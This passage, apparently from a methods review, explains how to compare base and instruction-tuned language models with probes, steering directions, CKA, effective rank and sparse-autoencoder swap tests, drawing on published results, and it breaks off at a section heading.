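The best compromise is to give both models the same plain text in the main test, then repeat it with the chat template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models to measure how well they agreed with a reference ranking of answers. The instruct model agreed better than its base model at every size, with or without the template, but the template made the measured margin much larger for two instruct models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' responses to predict whether they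 are related, was 1–3% more accurate when instruct models received prompts without a template.

Some tests require the model to answer a question, which a base model may not do unprompted. Du and colleagues solved this by showing every model the same four labeled examples, two true statements and two false ones, before the statement it had to judge. They also repeated part of the work on facts taken from the Tülu fine-tuning set, in case their general test statements were unlike the tuning data, and got the same result.

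A prompt's wording can also rely on what a model learns in post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies how a user's wrong opinion sways a model's answer. The original prompt, "I believe the answer is", relies on the model interpreting "I" as the user, which it largely learns to do in post-training. To compare the instruct model with the base model, the researchers replaced the opinion with a bare statement of the wrong answer in both models' prompts. They kept the chat template for the instruct model, so the prompts still differed in format.

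### Layer and token position

The layers of a base model and its instruct model correspond one to one, but the layer where a tool works best can still differ, and a good tool may do nothing in the wrong layer. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directions at three depths. In Qwen2.5-72B, the model's own direction caused no refusals a quarter or half of the way through the network and 100% refusal at three quarters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it caused 100% refusal at the two earlier depths and 6% at three quarters.

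A researcher should therefore try several layers with the native tools, use separate validation examples to choose one where both work, and use that layer for all four combinations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, set aside one of their own earlier plots because it used the layers with the best accuracy on the test set.

Laubrock distinguishes three token positions: the text being judged, the question after it, and the last position, where the answer begins. Information about the text can affect the answer only by passing through the later positions. In the authorship experiments, Laubrock swapped internal states between checkpoints to see which ones carried over the change in answers. From the middle layers on, the states after the text carried it over, but the states of the text itself did not. A probe that reads only the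 text could therefore miss the whole change, while a probe at the last position might pick up differences in how the models prepare an answer. Testing both positions separates those differences from changes in how the models represent the text.

### Four combinations and their controls

The researcher should build the tools by running both models on the same texts. If each model writes its own examples, a difference between the directions may reflect only a difference between the texts. Related texts also need to stay together when the data is split. Laubrock kept each human text and all AI texts derived from it in the same group, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic.

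An instruct model starts as a copy of its base model, so a researcher can usually copy a direction from one to the other unchanged. If the copied direction fails, a useful second test is to fit a linear map between the two models' activations on unlabelled text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that steering directions and probes need different maps. A steering direction goes through the map from the source model to the target model. A probe needs the reverse map, which brings the target model's activations into the space where the probe was trained. If the mapped version works where the copied one failed, tuning has probably moved the feature without destroying it.

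Refitting a probe can also help show whether tuning removed information or changed the direction that encodes it. Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish a frozen probe, fitted once and then applied to every checkpoint, from one refitted at each checkpoint. If a frozen probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after tuning but a refitted probe still reaches 90%, a linear probe can still read the information, but in a different direction. If the refitted probe also falls to 60%, that is evidence that information was lost.

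Steering tests need random directions of the same length as the real direction, because pushing the activations in any direction can change an answer. Armstrong and colleagues also used random directions at right angles to the native direction, so that a control couldn't work by partly overlapping with it. Every target model needs its own controls, because random directions can affect some models more than others. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, at different points in its pretraining to correct its errors on a memory task. Random directions corrected 5 of 324 errors early on and 21 of 271 at the end, so part of any increase in steering could come from the later model being easier to push in any direction.

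The strength of the push also matters. Armstrong and colleagues scaled it to the median norm of the target's activations, which is safer than the mean because a few tokens can have extreme norms. They then tried several strengths, chose the smallest at which the native direction worked, and used it for every direction in that target.

### Recovery and small native effects

Recovery compares a transferred tool with the native one:

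recovery = (transferred effect − no effect) / (native effect − no effect)

Recovery is the improvement from a transferred tool, such as a steering direction, divided by the improvement from the model's own tool. Both improvements are measured against the result with no tool. For example, if a model gives the desired answer 5% of the time without steering, 65% with its own direction and 50% with a transferred one, the improvements are 60 and 45 percentage points, so recovery is 45/60, or 75%.

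The recovery ratio becomes meaningless when the native effect is small. Armstrong and colleagues built a "correctness direction" to choose answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Llama-3.2-1B scored 37% without the direction and 34% with its own, a native effect of −3 points. A transferred direction that lowered the score to 31% would have a recovery of 200%, and one that raised it to 40% would have a recovery of −100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's own direction raised its score from 45% to 49%, so if a transferred direction got ten more of the 500 test questions right, recovery would rise by 50 percentage points.

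To avoid this, Armstrong and colleagues excluded targets whose own tool had too little effect in their study of 110 model pairs, requiring a native gain of at least 5 points for correctness and 30 points for refusal. Even above the threshold, small effects gave less stable results. Six of the eight weakest runs in one set of 500 had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, where the native direction raised refusal by only about 50 points.

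A fair test also builds the native and transferred tools in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues built their transferred directions from activations scaled to length 1, but their native refusal directions from raw activations. This mismatch made little difference in most models, but in Phi-3-mini, removing the native direction cut refusals of harmful prompts to 13% when it came from raw activations and only to 81% when it came from scaled ones. The transferred directions also failed in that model because of the scaling.

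Even when the native effect is large, recovery can hide the loss that the narrowing hypothesis predicts. Suppose a base model's own probe is 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. After tuning, the instruct model's own probe and the base model's probe both reach 70% on the instruct model. Recovery is 20/20, or 100%, although accuracy above chance has fallen by half, from 40 points to 20. A report should therefore give the native effects in both models as well as recovery.

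### Separating the source from the target

Forward and backward transfer differ in both source and target. The following invented numbers give the share of a model's answers that a steering direction changes, assuming none change without steering.

| Direction built in | Tested in the base model | Tested in the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% |
| Instruct model | 50% | 80% |

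Forward transfer, from the base model to the instruct model, is 90%, and backward transfer is 50%. In either target, the direction from the base model does 10 points better than the one from the instruct model. Either direction does 30 points better in the instruct model than in the base model. So 10 points of the 40-point gap come from the base model's better direction, and the other 30 come from the instruct model being an easier target. Someone who saw only the two transfer results might have concluded that the base model's representations were far more general.

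Recovery is 90/80, or about 113%, forward and 50/60, or about 83%, backward. Dividing by the native effect corrects for one target being easier, so the remaining difference reflects the better source.

Real results are rarely so tidy. Writing BI for a base direction tested in the instruct model, and so on, the split in general is:

source part = ½ · [(BB + BI) − (IB + II)]

target part = ½ · [(BI + II) − (BB + IB)]

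The two parts always add up to BI − IB, but each is an average. If the instruct model's own direction had scored 100% instead of 80%, the source part would be zero, even though each direction would work 10 points better than the other in the model it came from. So it is best to report all four numbers.

Researchers often leave out one of the four combinations of training and test model. Du and colleagues' main results for truthfulness probes cover base to base, base to instruct and instruct to instruct, but not instruct to base. They conclude that these probes transfer in both directions, although those results only support transfer from base to instruct.

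Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that makes a model backtrack, meaning that it drops a line of reasoning and tries another. They used the same reasoning texts to compute one direction in Llama-3.1-8B and another in a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning, then tested each direction in both models. Both directions caused backtracking in the reasoning model, about equally well, and neither did in the base model. The difference is almost entirely a target effect, meaning that it depends on which model the direction is applied to. Backward recovery isn't meaningful here because the base model's native effect is about zero.

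The same problem arises when an effect grows across checkpoints. In the memory task, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B towards the answer that a probe had read from its activations. This corrected 19% of errors at step 8,000 and 64% at the end of pretraining. Steering towards the right answer instead corrected 80% at step 8,000 and 89% at the end. The model could therefore respond to correct steering quite early, and much of the later growth may have come from the probe choosing the right answer more often. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, both correction rates rose steeply, so the model's responsiveness probably grew too.

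Testing a single concept isn't enough to show that one model is a better source than the other. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies a different kind of transfer, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's outputs. It compares how much of a trait each model passes on with how much it picks up, and the difference was much larger for "dog" than for "cat", "lion" or "pig".

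### Reading one-way transfer

If only forward transfer works, tuning may have added features without removing any. The base model's tool would still work because the features it uses remain in the instruct model, while the instruct model's tool would rely partly on features the base model lacks. Du and colleagues' experiments, which copied internal states between models, fit this reading. States copied within the base model affected its answers, at nearly the same layers and tokens as in the instruct model, so the one-way result can't be explained by the base model being unresponsive to copied states.

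Ward and colleagues also found that only forward transfer worked, but in their test the base model didn't respond to its own direction either. The base and instruct directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which suggests that they represent much the same thing. Ward and colleagues conclude that tuning gave an existing representation a new use. Testing whether the native tool works in the base model distinguishes this case from one in which tuning added features.

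If only backward transfer works, tuning may have strengthened a signal that was weak in the base model. A direction built from that weak signal contains more noise, so it may fail in the instruct model, while the cleaner direction from the instruct model still works in the base model. Du and colleagues describe this pattern for refusal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* shows what such strengthening can look like in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper measures the effect of individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. The ten early heads that most strongly carried a stated wrong answer in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. The late heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

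Narrowing could produce the same one-way result. Suppose the base model represents a concept along two directions and tuning keeps only one of them. A tool built on the base model combines both directions and may work poorly after tuning, while a tool built on the instruct model uses the remaining one and works in both models. Building the base model's tool from more examples can help distinguish narrowing from a faint signal. More data should reduce the noise in the estimate of a faint signal and improve forward transfer, but it can't restore a direction that the instruct model no longer uses.

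If both transfers fail but both native tools work, tuning has either moved the feature or replaced it with another that serves the same function. If a mapped tool works, that suggests tuning moved the feature. If both transfers work, the models share the feature, and any narrowing must appear elsewhere, such as in transfer across data.

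## Measuring the shape and dimension of representations

A probe or steering test covers one concept at a time, so a researcher could run dozens and still miss the features that tuning damaged. Shape measures use all of a layer's activations at once and take little compute, but a change in any of them can have several explanations besides narrowing.

### Centered kernel alignment

To compute centered kernel alignment (CKA), a researcher runs the same n texts through both models and collects one vector per text from a chosen layer. The vectors form the rows of two matrices, X for the base model and Y for the instruct model. After subtracting each matrix's average row, the researcher takes the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each table records how alike one model's representations of any two texts are. CKA is the cosine similarity between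 the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of texts. *RegMean++* (2025), a paper on merging models, points out that CKA stays the same when representations are rotated or uniformly scaled, but can change under other linear changes, such as stretching in one direction.

If a layer has only two features, which are uncorrelated, and tuning changes only their size, CKA equals the cosine similarity between the list of their variances before tuning and the list after.

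| What tuning does | Variances of A and B before | After | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the size of B | 1, 1 | 1, 9 | 0.78 |
| Deletes B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| Deletes B, which was weak | 9, 1 | 9, 0 | 0.99 |

A linear probe can still read both features after B triples in size. If tuning instead deletes B, the information is gone, yet CKA is only slightly lower. Deleting B hardly affects CKA if B had little variance to begin with. An index called SVCCA ignores stretching, but Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) note in *Layer by Layer* that it needs more texts than the representations have dimensions, which means more than 4,096 texts for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

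CKA can also stay high in a real model whose directions have changed. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B represents eight quantities, such as how surprising the latest token was. They binned layer 21 activations by each quantity and compared the bin averages between the base and instruct models. When both models read the same web text, the directions largely agreed, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the instruct model read its own replies instead, every cosine similarity with the base model was negative, ranging from −0.38 to −0.06, but CKA was still at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities.

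The high CKA values may result partly from the binning. The bins follow the same quantity from low to high in both models, so the averages form an ordered curve in each, and two such curves will often have similar shapes. G. and Lindsey also report lower CKA values, of 0.2 to 0.5, elsewhere in the paper. The evidence that the direction changed is stronger than the evidence that the shape was preserved.

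Tuning may not have caused the change in direction. In a control experiment, G. and Lindsey kept the instruct model and chat format the same but replaced the model's replies with another model's. The directions for its own text and for the other model's text were nearly as different as before, so much of the change depends on who wrote the text. They didn't run the same analysis on the base model with chat replies, which would have shown whether the base model already had separate directions for chat replies.

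To separate rotation from reshaping, one can find the rotation that brings the base model's vectors closest to the instruct model's, then measure the remaining difference. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses this method, orthogonal Procrustes, to compare layers within a model.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Nearest-neighbour overlap, the index that Wolfram and Schein used, depends on fine detail because it compares only each text's k closest texts. In the example where tuning deletes a weak feature and CKA stays at 0.99, most of the nearest neighbours would change, and the overlap would fall below 0.2 with 2,048 texts, k = 10 and normally distributed features. But a real layer has far more than two features, so losing one weak feature might not noticeably change either index.

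Some overlap occurs by chance, especially in small samples. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) corrects for this with

A = (m − κ) / (1 − κ), where κ = k / (n − 1)

Here m is the measured overlap, n is the number of items and κ is the overlap expected by chance. A is 1 if all the neighbours match and averages 0 for random rankings. With k = 10, a measured overlap of 0.30 gives an A of 0.22 for 101 texts, where κ is 0.1, and about 0.30 for 2,048 texts.

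Even corrected scores aren't comparable between samples of different sizes. In a larger sample, a text's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so two models' representations have to match in finer detail to give the same ten. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested an earlier finding that better language models share more neighbours with an image model. The trend weakened when the sample grew from 1,024 items to about a million. A comparison of base and instruct models should therefore use the same texts, n and k throughout. The kind of text also matters, as the results for Gemma-2-9B on web text and on instructions showed.

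### Effective rank

A layer with 4,096 numbers per token may in practice use far fewer dimensions, because most of the variance lies along a few directions. To count them, a researcher finds the principal axes of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variance at right angles to one another, and works out the share pᵢ of the total variance along each. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

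The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. For example, if four directions have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.250 to the entropy and the others contribute 0.230 each, for a total of 0.940. The effective rank is then e^0.940, or about 2.6. If the four shares were equal, the effective rank would be exactly 4.

Another common measure is the participation ratio, which equals 1 / Σ pᵢ². *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. Some researchers simply count how many principal axes they need to reach 99% of the variance. The three measures can differ considerably:

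| Variance shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Axes for 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3 |

All three rows could describe the same four features at different sizes. A drop in rank from 4.0 to 1.2 might then not reduce a linear probe's accuracy, except that noise makes weak features harder to read. Conversely, a model could replace one feature with another of equal variance without changing the rank.

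Variance along a direction is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations of OLMo-2-7B. The model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, worse than guessing among four options. Keeping the top 50 raised it to 30.8%.

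The result also depends on which vectors go into the calculation. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes the spread among the tokens of one prompt from the spread among different prompts. The model may be discarding detail within each text if the spread among tokens shrinks, while a smaller spread among prompts means that it represents different texts more alike. The second change is closer to what the narrowing hypothesis predicts.

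The rank of a model's weights is different from the rank of its activations. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after 29 post-training steps and found that their effective rank barely changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports pronounced changes in the weights' spectrum after supervised fine-tuning, but very small ones after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even if the spectrum stayed the same, the rank of the activations could change, because rotating a weight matrix changes which parts of its input it amplifies, and so how evenly its output is spread.

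### How rank changes during post-training

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank throughout the training of several open models, using the last token's vector at the last layer. For pretraining, they computed it from 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens each. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again while scores on many tasks kept improving.

In the post-training checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell during RLVR. If effective rank measured generality, SFT and DPO would have made the representations more general, and RLVR would have made them less general.

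Their experiments with OLMo-2-1B give a reason to doubt that reading. They took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 assistant conversations. Later checkpoints had lower loss after tuning on held-out conversations from the same dataset. On AlpacaFarm, a different set of conversations, the loss levelled off or rose slightly, while the effective rank of the checkpoints increased.

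Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge which copy gave better answers to AlpacaEval, a related set of prompts. They expected the AlpacaFarm copy to win, since its training data resembled the test. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of comparisons when both copies started from an early checkpoint and 9% when they started from a late one. They conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, in line with the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues described. But the win rate could also have fallen because the AlpacaFarm copies improved faster, without the Anthropic-HH copies getting any worse.

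These experiments show that a higher-rank starting point can produce a tuned model that is no better, or slightly worse, on unfamiliar conversations. They varied the length of pretraining and used the same SFT each time, so they don't show that SFT itself made OLMo-2-1B less robust. Still, together with the rise in rank during Tülu's SFT stage, the results mean that a researcher can't take added dimensions as a sign that a model has become more general. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT adds dimensions to store specific instructions and answers, which would help with familiar examples but do little for others. SFT may also add and remove features at the same time, as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports, and rank measures only the net effect on how spread out the representations are.

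Lower rank doesn't reliably indicate worse performance either. Across the pretraining checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy tended to be higher when rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also improved while rank was growing, so the relationship changes sign partway through training.

For the RLVR stage, Li and colleagues compared the model after 2,400 training steps with the DPO model it started from, on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, they drew N = 512 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this over the problems:

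pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N, so the fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. The RLVR model scored higher than the DPO model at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

Such a reversal happens when one model reliably solves some problems and the other has a small chance of solving each of many problems. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores about 28% at k = 16 and 99% at k = 256. RLVR seems to have made the Tülu model more like the one that reliably solves some problems.

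The fall in rank may not have caused the loss of variety, because both could have a common cause. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the last token's vector at the last layer. If training concentrates those probabilities on fewer tokens, the rank might fall at that layer even though earlier layers hold as much information as before. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". A causal test would have to change the rank while keeping the training data and the score on the trained task the same.

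### Fewer dimensions with clearer groups

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) compared eight base models with their instruct versions on 224 prompts that called for one-token answers. The prompts fell into 14 groups, some of which differed only in wording. Guda first removed the direction that the output layer uses for the predicted token, then looked at the directions along which the remaining activations differed most between prompts.

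| Measure | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.89 to 7.21 | 3.60 to 5.00 |
| Number of active directions | 2 to 18 | 4 to 8 |
| Separation of prompt groups (Cohen's d) | 0.47 to 1.35 | 1.55 to 1.91 |
| Effect of rewording a prompt | up to 0.26 | up to 0.063 |

The participation ratio didn't consistently rise or fall. The number of active directions fell in seven of the eight pairs, but the groups became easier to tell apart in all eight. Some of the lost variance seems to have come from differences in wording, so a probe for a prompt's meaning might transfer better to new phrasings after tuning, even though the model uses fewer directions.

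A probe for the wording might do worse in this part of the representation, but details that distinguish similar prompts may remain in the thousands of lower-variance directions that Guda analysed separately. In those directions, prompts from the same group were generally further apart than prompts from different groups, and tuning strengthened this pattern in seven of the eight pairs.

Instruction tuning doesn't always make groups clearer, however. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how well two model pairs grouped texts by emotion, using a silhouette score that is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. The score rose from 0.044 to 0.091 between the base and instruct versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four scores are low, so the groups overlapped heavily in every model. In the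 Llama pair, the score for grouping texts by the test set they came from fell from 0.117 to 0.066, so tuning apparently made emotion more prominent and the source of the text less so.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models matched human similarity judgments better than other models did and clustered items of the same category more tightly. A representation closer to human categories may be more useful for most concepts that people want to probe, but less useful for distinctions within a category.

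### Where layers become task-specific

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues made an early attempt to locate the effects of instruction tuning. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks together and a separate copy on each task alone. For each task, they used CKA to measure how similar the single-task copy's representations were to those of the multi-task model and the original base model. They took high similarity to the single-task copy as a sign that a model represents what that task needs.

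The base model was very similar to the single-task copies in the early layers and less so in later ones. Similarity remained high for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection but was low for translation and summarization. The multi-task model followed a different pattern across what Zhao and colleagues called the shared, transition and refinement layers. In the shared layers (1 to 9), it was often less similar to the single-task copies than the base model was. It became almost identical to them in the transition layers (10 to 15) and stayed close in the refinement layers (16 to 32).

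They also counted the axes needed to explain 99% of the variance within each task. The base and multi-task models needed similar numbers in the shared layers, but the multi-task model needed more from the transition layers on. So the layers that had become most task-specific also used more dimensions, whereas simple narrowing would have reduced the number.

Zhao and colleagues took the lower similarity in layers 1 to 9 as a sign that the multi-task model had learned more general representations there. The result is weak evidence for this, because training on one task may barely change the early layers, and the single-task copies would then still resemble the base model. The multi-task model could also train for up to 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the others, so it had more opportunity to change.

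The three-part division did not hold on seven tasks left out of the multi-task training, because similarity varied too much between tasks to show a transition. In the middle and later layers, the multi-task model's similarity to the single-task copies still came to match and then exceed the base model's. This is mild evidence against narrowing, since tuning on other tasks seems to have moved the representations towards what the new tasks need. But the single-task copies had also learned to follow written instructions, so some of the similarity may reflect that shared training. All the copies were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Full fine-tuning could change the layers differently.

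### Collapse over successive stages

Most instruct models go through several stages of training, so small declines in effective rank at each stage could add up. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report such a decline in Qwen2.5-1.5B over four rounds of SFT, measuring effective rank as a share of the layer's dimensions. After each round, they also trained the model briefly on a new task and recorded its score.

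| Checkpoint | Effective rank (share of dimensions) | Score after training on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| After maths | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 0.58 | 60.7 |

A short "refresh" on general instructions afterwards raised the rank to 0.64 and the score to 65.2.

The paper supports this result only weakly, though the result would be some of the most direct evidence for narrowing if it held up. The paper doesn't name the training datasets or the new task. It describes a regression to test whether rank predicts later learning but gives no coefficients, and a table on the statistical analysis lists the "evidence needed" for each question instead of results. Rank and score also fall together at every round, so anything else that builds up during training, such as distance from the base model's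 weights, would predict the score about as well.

The first-round result also conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding, since general instruction tuning lowered the rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B but raised it in Tülu 3.1. The difference could come from the measurement, because Liu, Chen and colleagues pooled all the tokens of 12,000 prompts and responses, while Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text. The difference could also come from the training, because most of the Qwen runs used LoRA. Measuring both kinds of rank on the same checkpoints would help tell these explanations apart.

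## Reusing sparse autoencoders between a base model and its instruct model

Effective rank and CKA reduce a whole layer to one number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same layer into thousands of features, so applying a base model's SAE to its instruct model tests thousands of concepts at once. The test is also useful in practice because training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and many of the published ones exist only for base models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen team, covers seven models, six of them base models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took an SAE with 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model and used it to analyze conversations in post-trained versions.

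### The swap test

In a swap test, a researcher trains one SAE on each model, using the same settings and text, and then inserts each SAE into both models. To insert an SAE, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activations x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and runs the rest of the model. The researcher then records three numbers.

Explained variance measures how close the reconstruction is:

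explained variance = 1 − mean‖x − x̂‖² / mean‖x − μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs the average scores 0%. A negative score means the reconstruction is less accurate than using the average activation.

Added loss measures how much the model's next-token predictions suffer:

added loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x

Many papers report recovered loss instead. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it as (H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H\* is its loss with the SAE inserted and H₀ is its loss when the layer's activations are set to zero. Zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the middle layer raises the loss from 1.51 to 10.37. An SAE that adds 0.28 to the loss therefore has a recovered loss of about 97%, and one that adds less than half as much scores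 99%.

The third number is how many features are active per token. More active features usually give a closer reconstruction, so two SAEs are only comparable if they have similar numbers of active features. A TopK SAE always uses k features per token, but an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty can use a different number when it is applied to another model.

Added loss on its own is weak evidence that features have carried over. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. The SAEs with random directions matched the fully trained ones on the model's loss, although in one comparison they explained only 43% of the variance, while the fully trained ones explained 81%.

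The two directions of the swap also test different things.

| What tuning does to the features | Base SAE in the instruct model | Instruct SAE in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes some | Works | Fails |
| Adds some | Fails | Works |
| Changes when they are active | Works | Works |
| Moves them to new directions | Fails | Fails |

If instruction tuning deletes a feature, that feature stays inactive when the base SAE is applied to the instruct model, and the SAE reconstructs the rest as well as before. Good transfer in this forward direction is therefore compatible with narrowing. The instruct SAE, by contrast, would lack the deleted feature and so fail to reconstruct it in the base model. Most published tests cover only the forward direction.

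### The first three model pairs

In 2024, researchers ran the first swap tests in both directions, on the middle layers of three model pairs. They trained every SAE on web text and tested it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text, without a chat template.

| Model pair | SAE from | Inserted in | Active features | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
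| | Instruct | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| | Instruct | Instruct | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| | Base | Instruct | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Base | Base | 22 | 0.36 | 74.4% |
| | Instruct | Base | 44 | 0.38 | 69.9% |
| | Instruct | Instruct | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| | Base | Instruct | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | Base | 39 | 0.45 | 77.6% |
| | Instruct | Base | 6,928 | 96.19 | −266,213% |
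| | Instruct | Instruct | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| | Base | Instruct | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

The base SAE explained 8.3 points less variance than the native SAE in the Mistral instruct model, while the instruct SAE explained 15.5 points less than the native SAE in the base model. This is consistent with narrowing, since the instruct SAE seems to miss more of what the base model represents than the base SAE misses of what the instruct model represents.

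Qwen shows the opposite pattern, with the base SAE losing 16.9 points in the instruct model and the instruct SAE losing only 4.5 in the base model. The two models still differ when the results are split into source and target parts, as for steering directions. Averaged over both targets, the base SAE was better by 3.6 points for Mistral, and the instruct SAE was better by 6.2 points for Qwen. Each model had only one SAE, with no repeats from different random starts, so it's hard to say whether either difference is larger than chance alone would produce.

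Differences in the number of active features may explain much of the asymmetry. In both pairs, the SAE that transferred badly used fewer features than the native SAE (72 against 95 in the Mistral base model, and 18 against 27 in the Qwen instruct model), while the SAE that transferred better used more. A change in the scale of the activations could cause this, because a feature in these SAEs switches on only when its value passes a threshold. Training SAEs at several sparsity levels and comparing them at equal numbers of active features would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

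The added losses are mostly reassuring, but in the Qwen instruct model, the base SAE oddly added less loss than the native SAE (0.24 against 0.43) despite explaining much less of the variance. This may be because the test used web text, which the instruct model predicts worse than the base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29). A base SAE can't reproduce everything that tuning has added, and leaving some of it out may make the instruct model predict web text more like the base model does. In that case, the low added loss would be partly due to missing features.

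Results on conversations fit this explanation. When reconstructing the instruct model's activations for its own replies, the base SAE added 0.69 to the loss and explained 57.0% of the variance, while the native SAE added 0.58 and explained 66.6%. On the users' instructions, which instruct models don't learn to predict during tuning, the base SAE lowered the loss by 0.51. For Mistral, the two SAEs were closer on replies. The base SAE added 0.33 to the loss and explained 49.7% of the variance, while the native SAE added 0.30 and explained 54.4%.

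### The Gemma failure

Neither SAE transferred between the Gemma v1 2B base and instruct models. The instruct SAE activated more than a fifth of its 32,768 features on an average base-model token, and using it ruined the base model's predictions. The SAEs probably failed to transfer because the weights of this pair differ far more than those of most base and instruct models. The failure doesn't show whether instruction tuning deleted features or moved them.

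The failure doesn't extend to Gemma 2, the next generation of the model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) inserted an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model into both the base and instruct models. The SAE increased the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the instruct model. These increases are similar, but the loss rose a lot even in the model the SAE was trained on.

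*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* investigated ways to predict such failures without training a second SAE. It compared each base model's activations with those of its finetuned version on the same tokens, then tested the base SAEs on a version of Mistral-7B tuned for maths and a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned first as an assistant and then for Python.

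| | Mistral-7B, maths | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the base model's activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Added loss, base model → tuned model | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base model → tuned model | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Cosine similarity is quick to compute and gave the right indication in both cases, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. The correlations in the last row come from samples of about 1,000 features each. Even in the Gemma model, roughly 10% of the sampled features had a correlation above 0.8. Some base-model features may therefore still respond to the same things after tuning, even when the overall reconstruction fails, although the researchers warn that this could be noise.

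More features can become active after instruction tuning without the model having learned new concepts. Almost half of the Gemma SAE's features never activated in the base model, and nearly all of those activated in the instruct model. They activated very weakly, so they were probably responding to a small shift in the model's activations.

### Tokens with extreme activations

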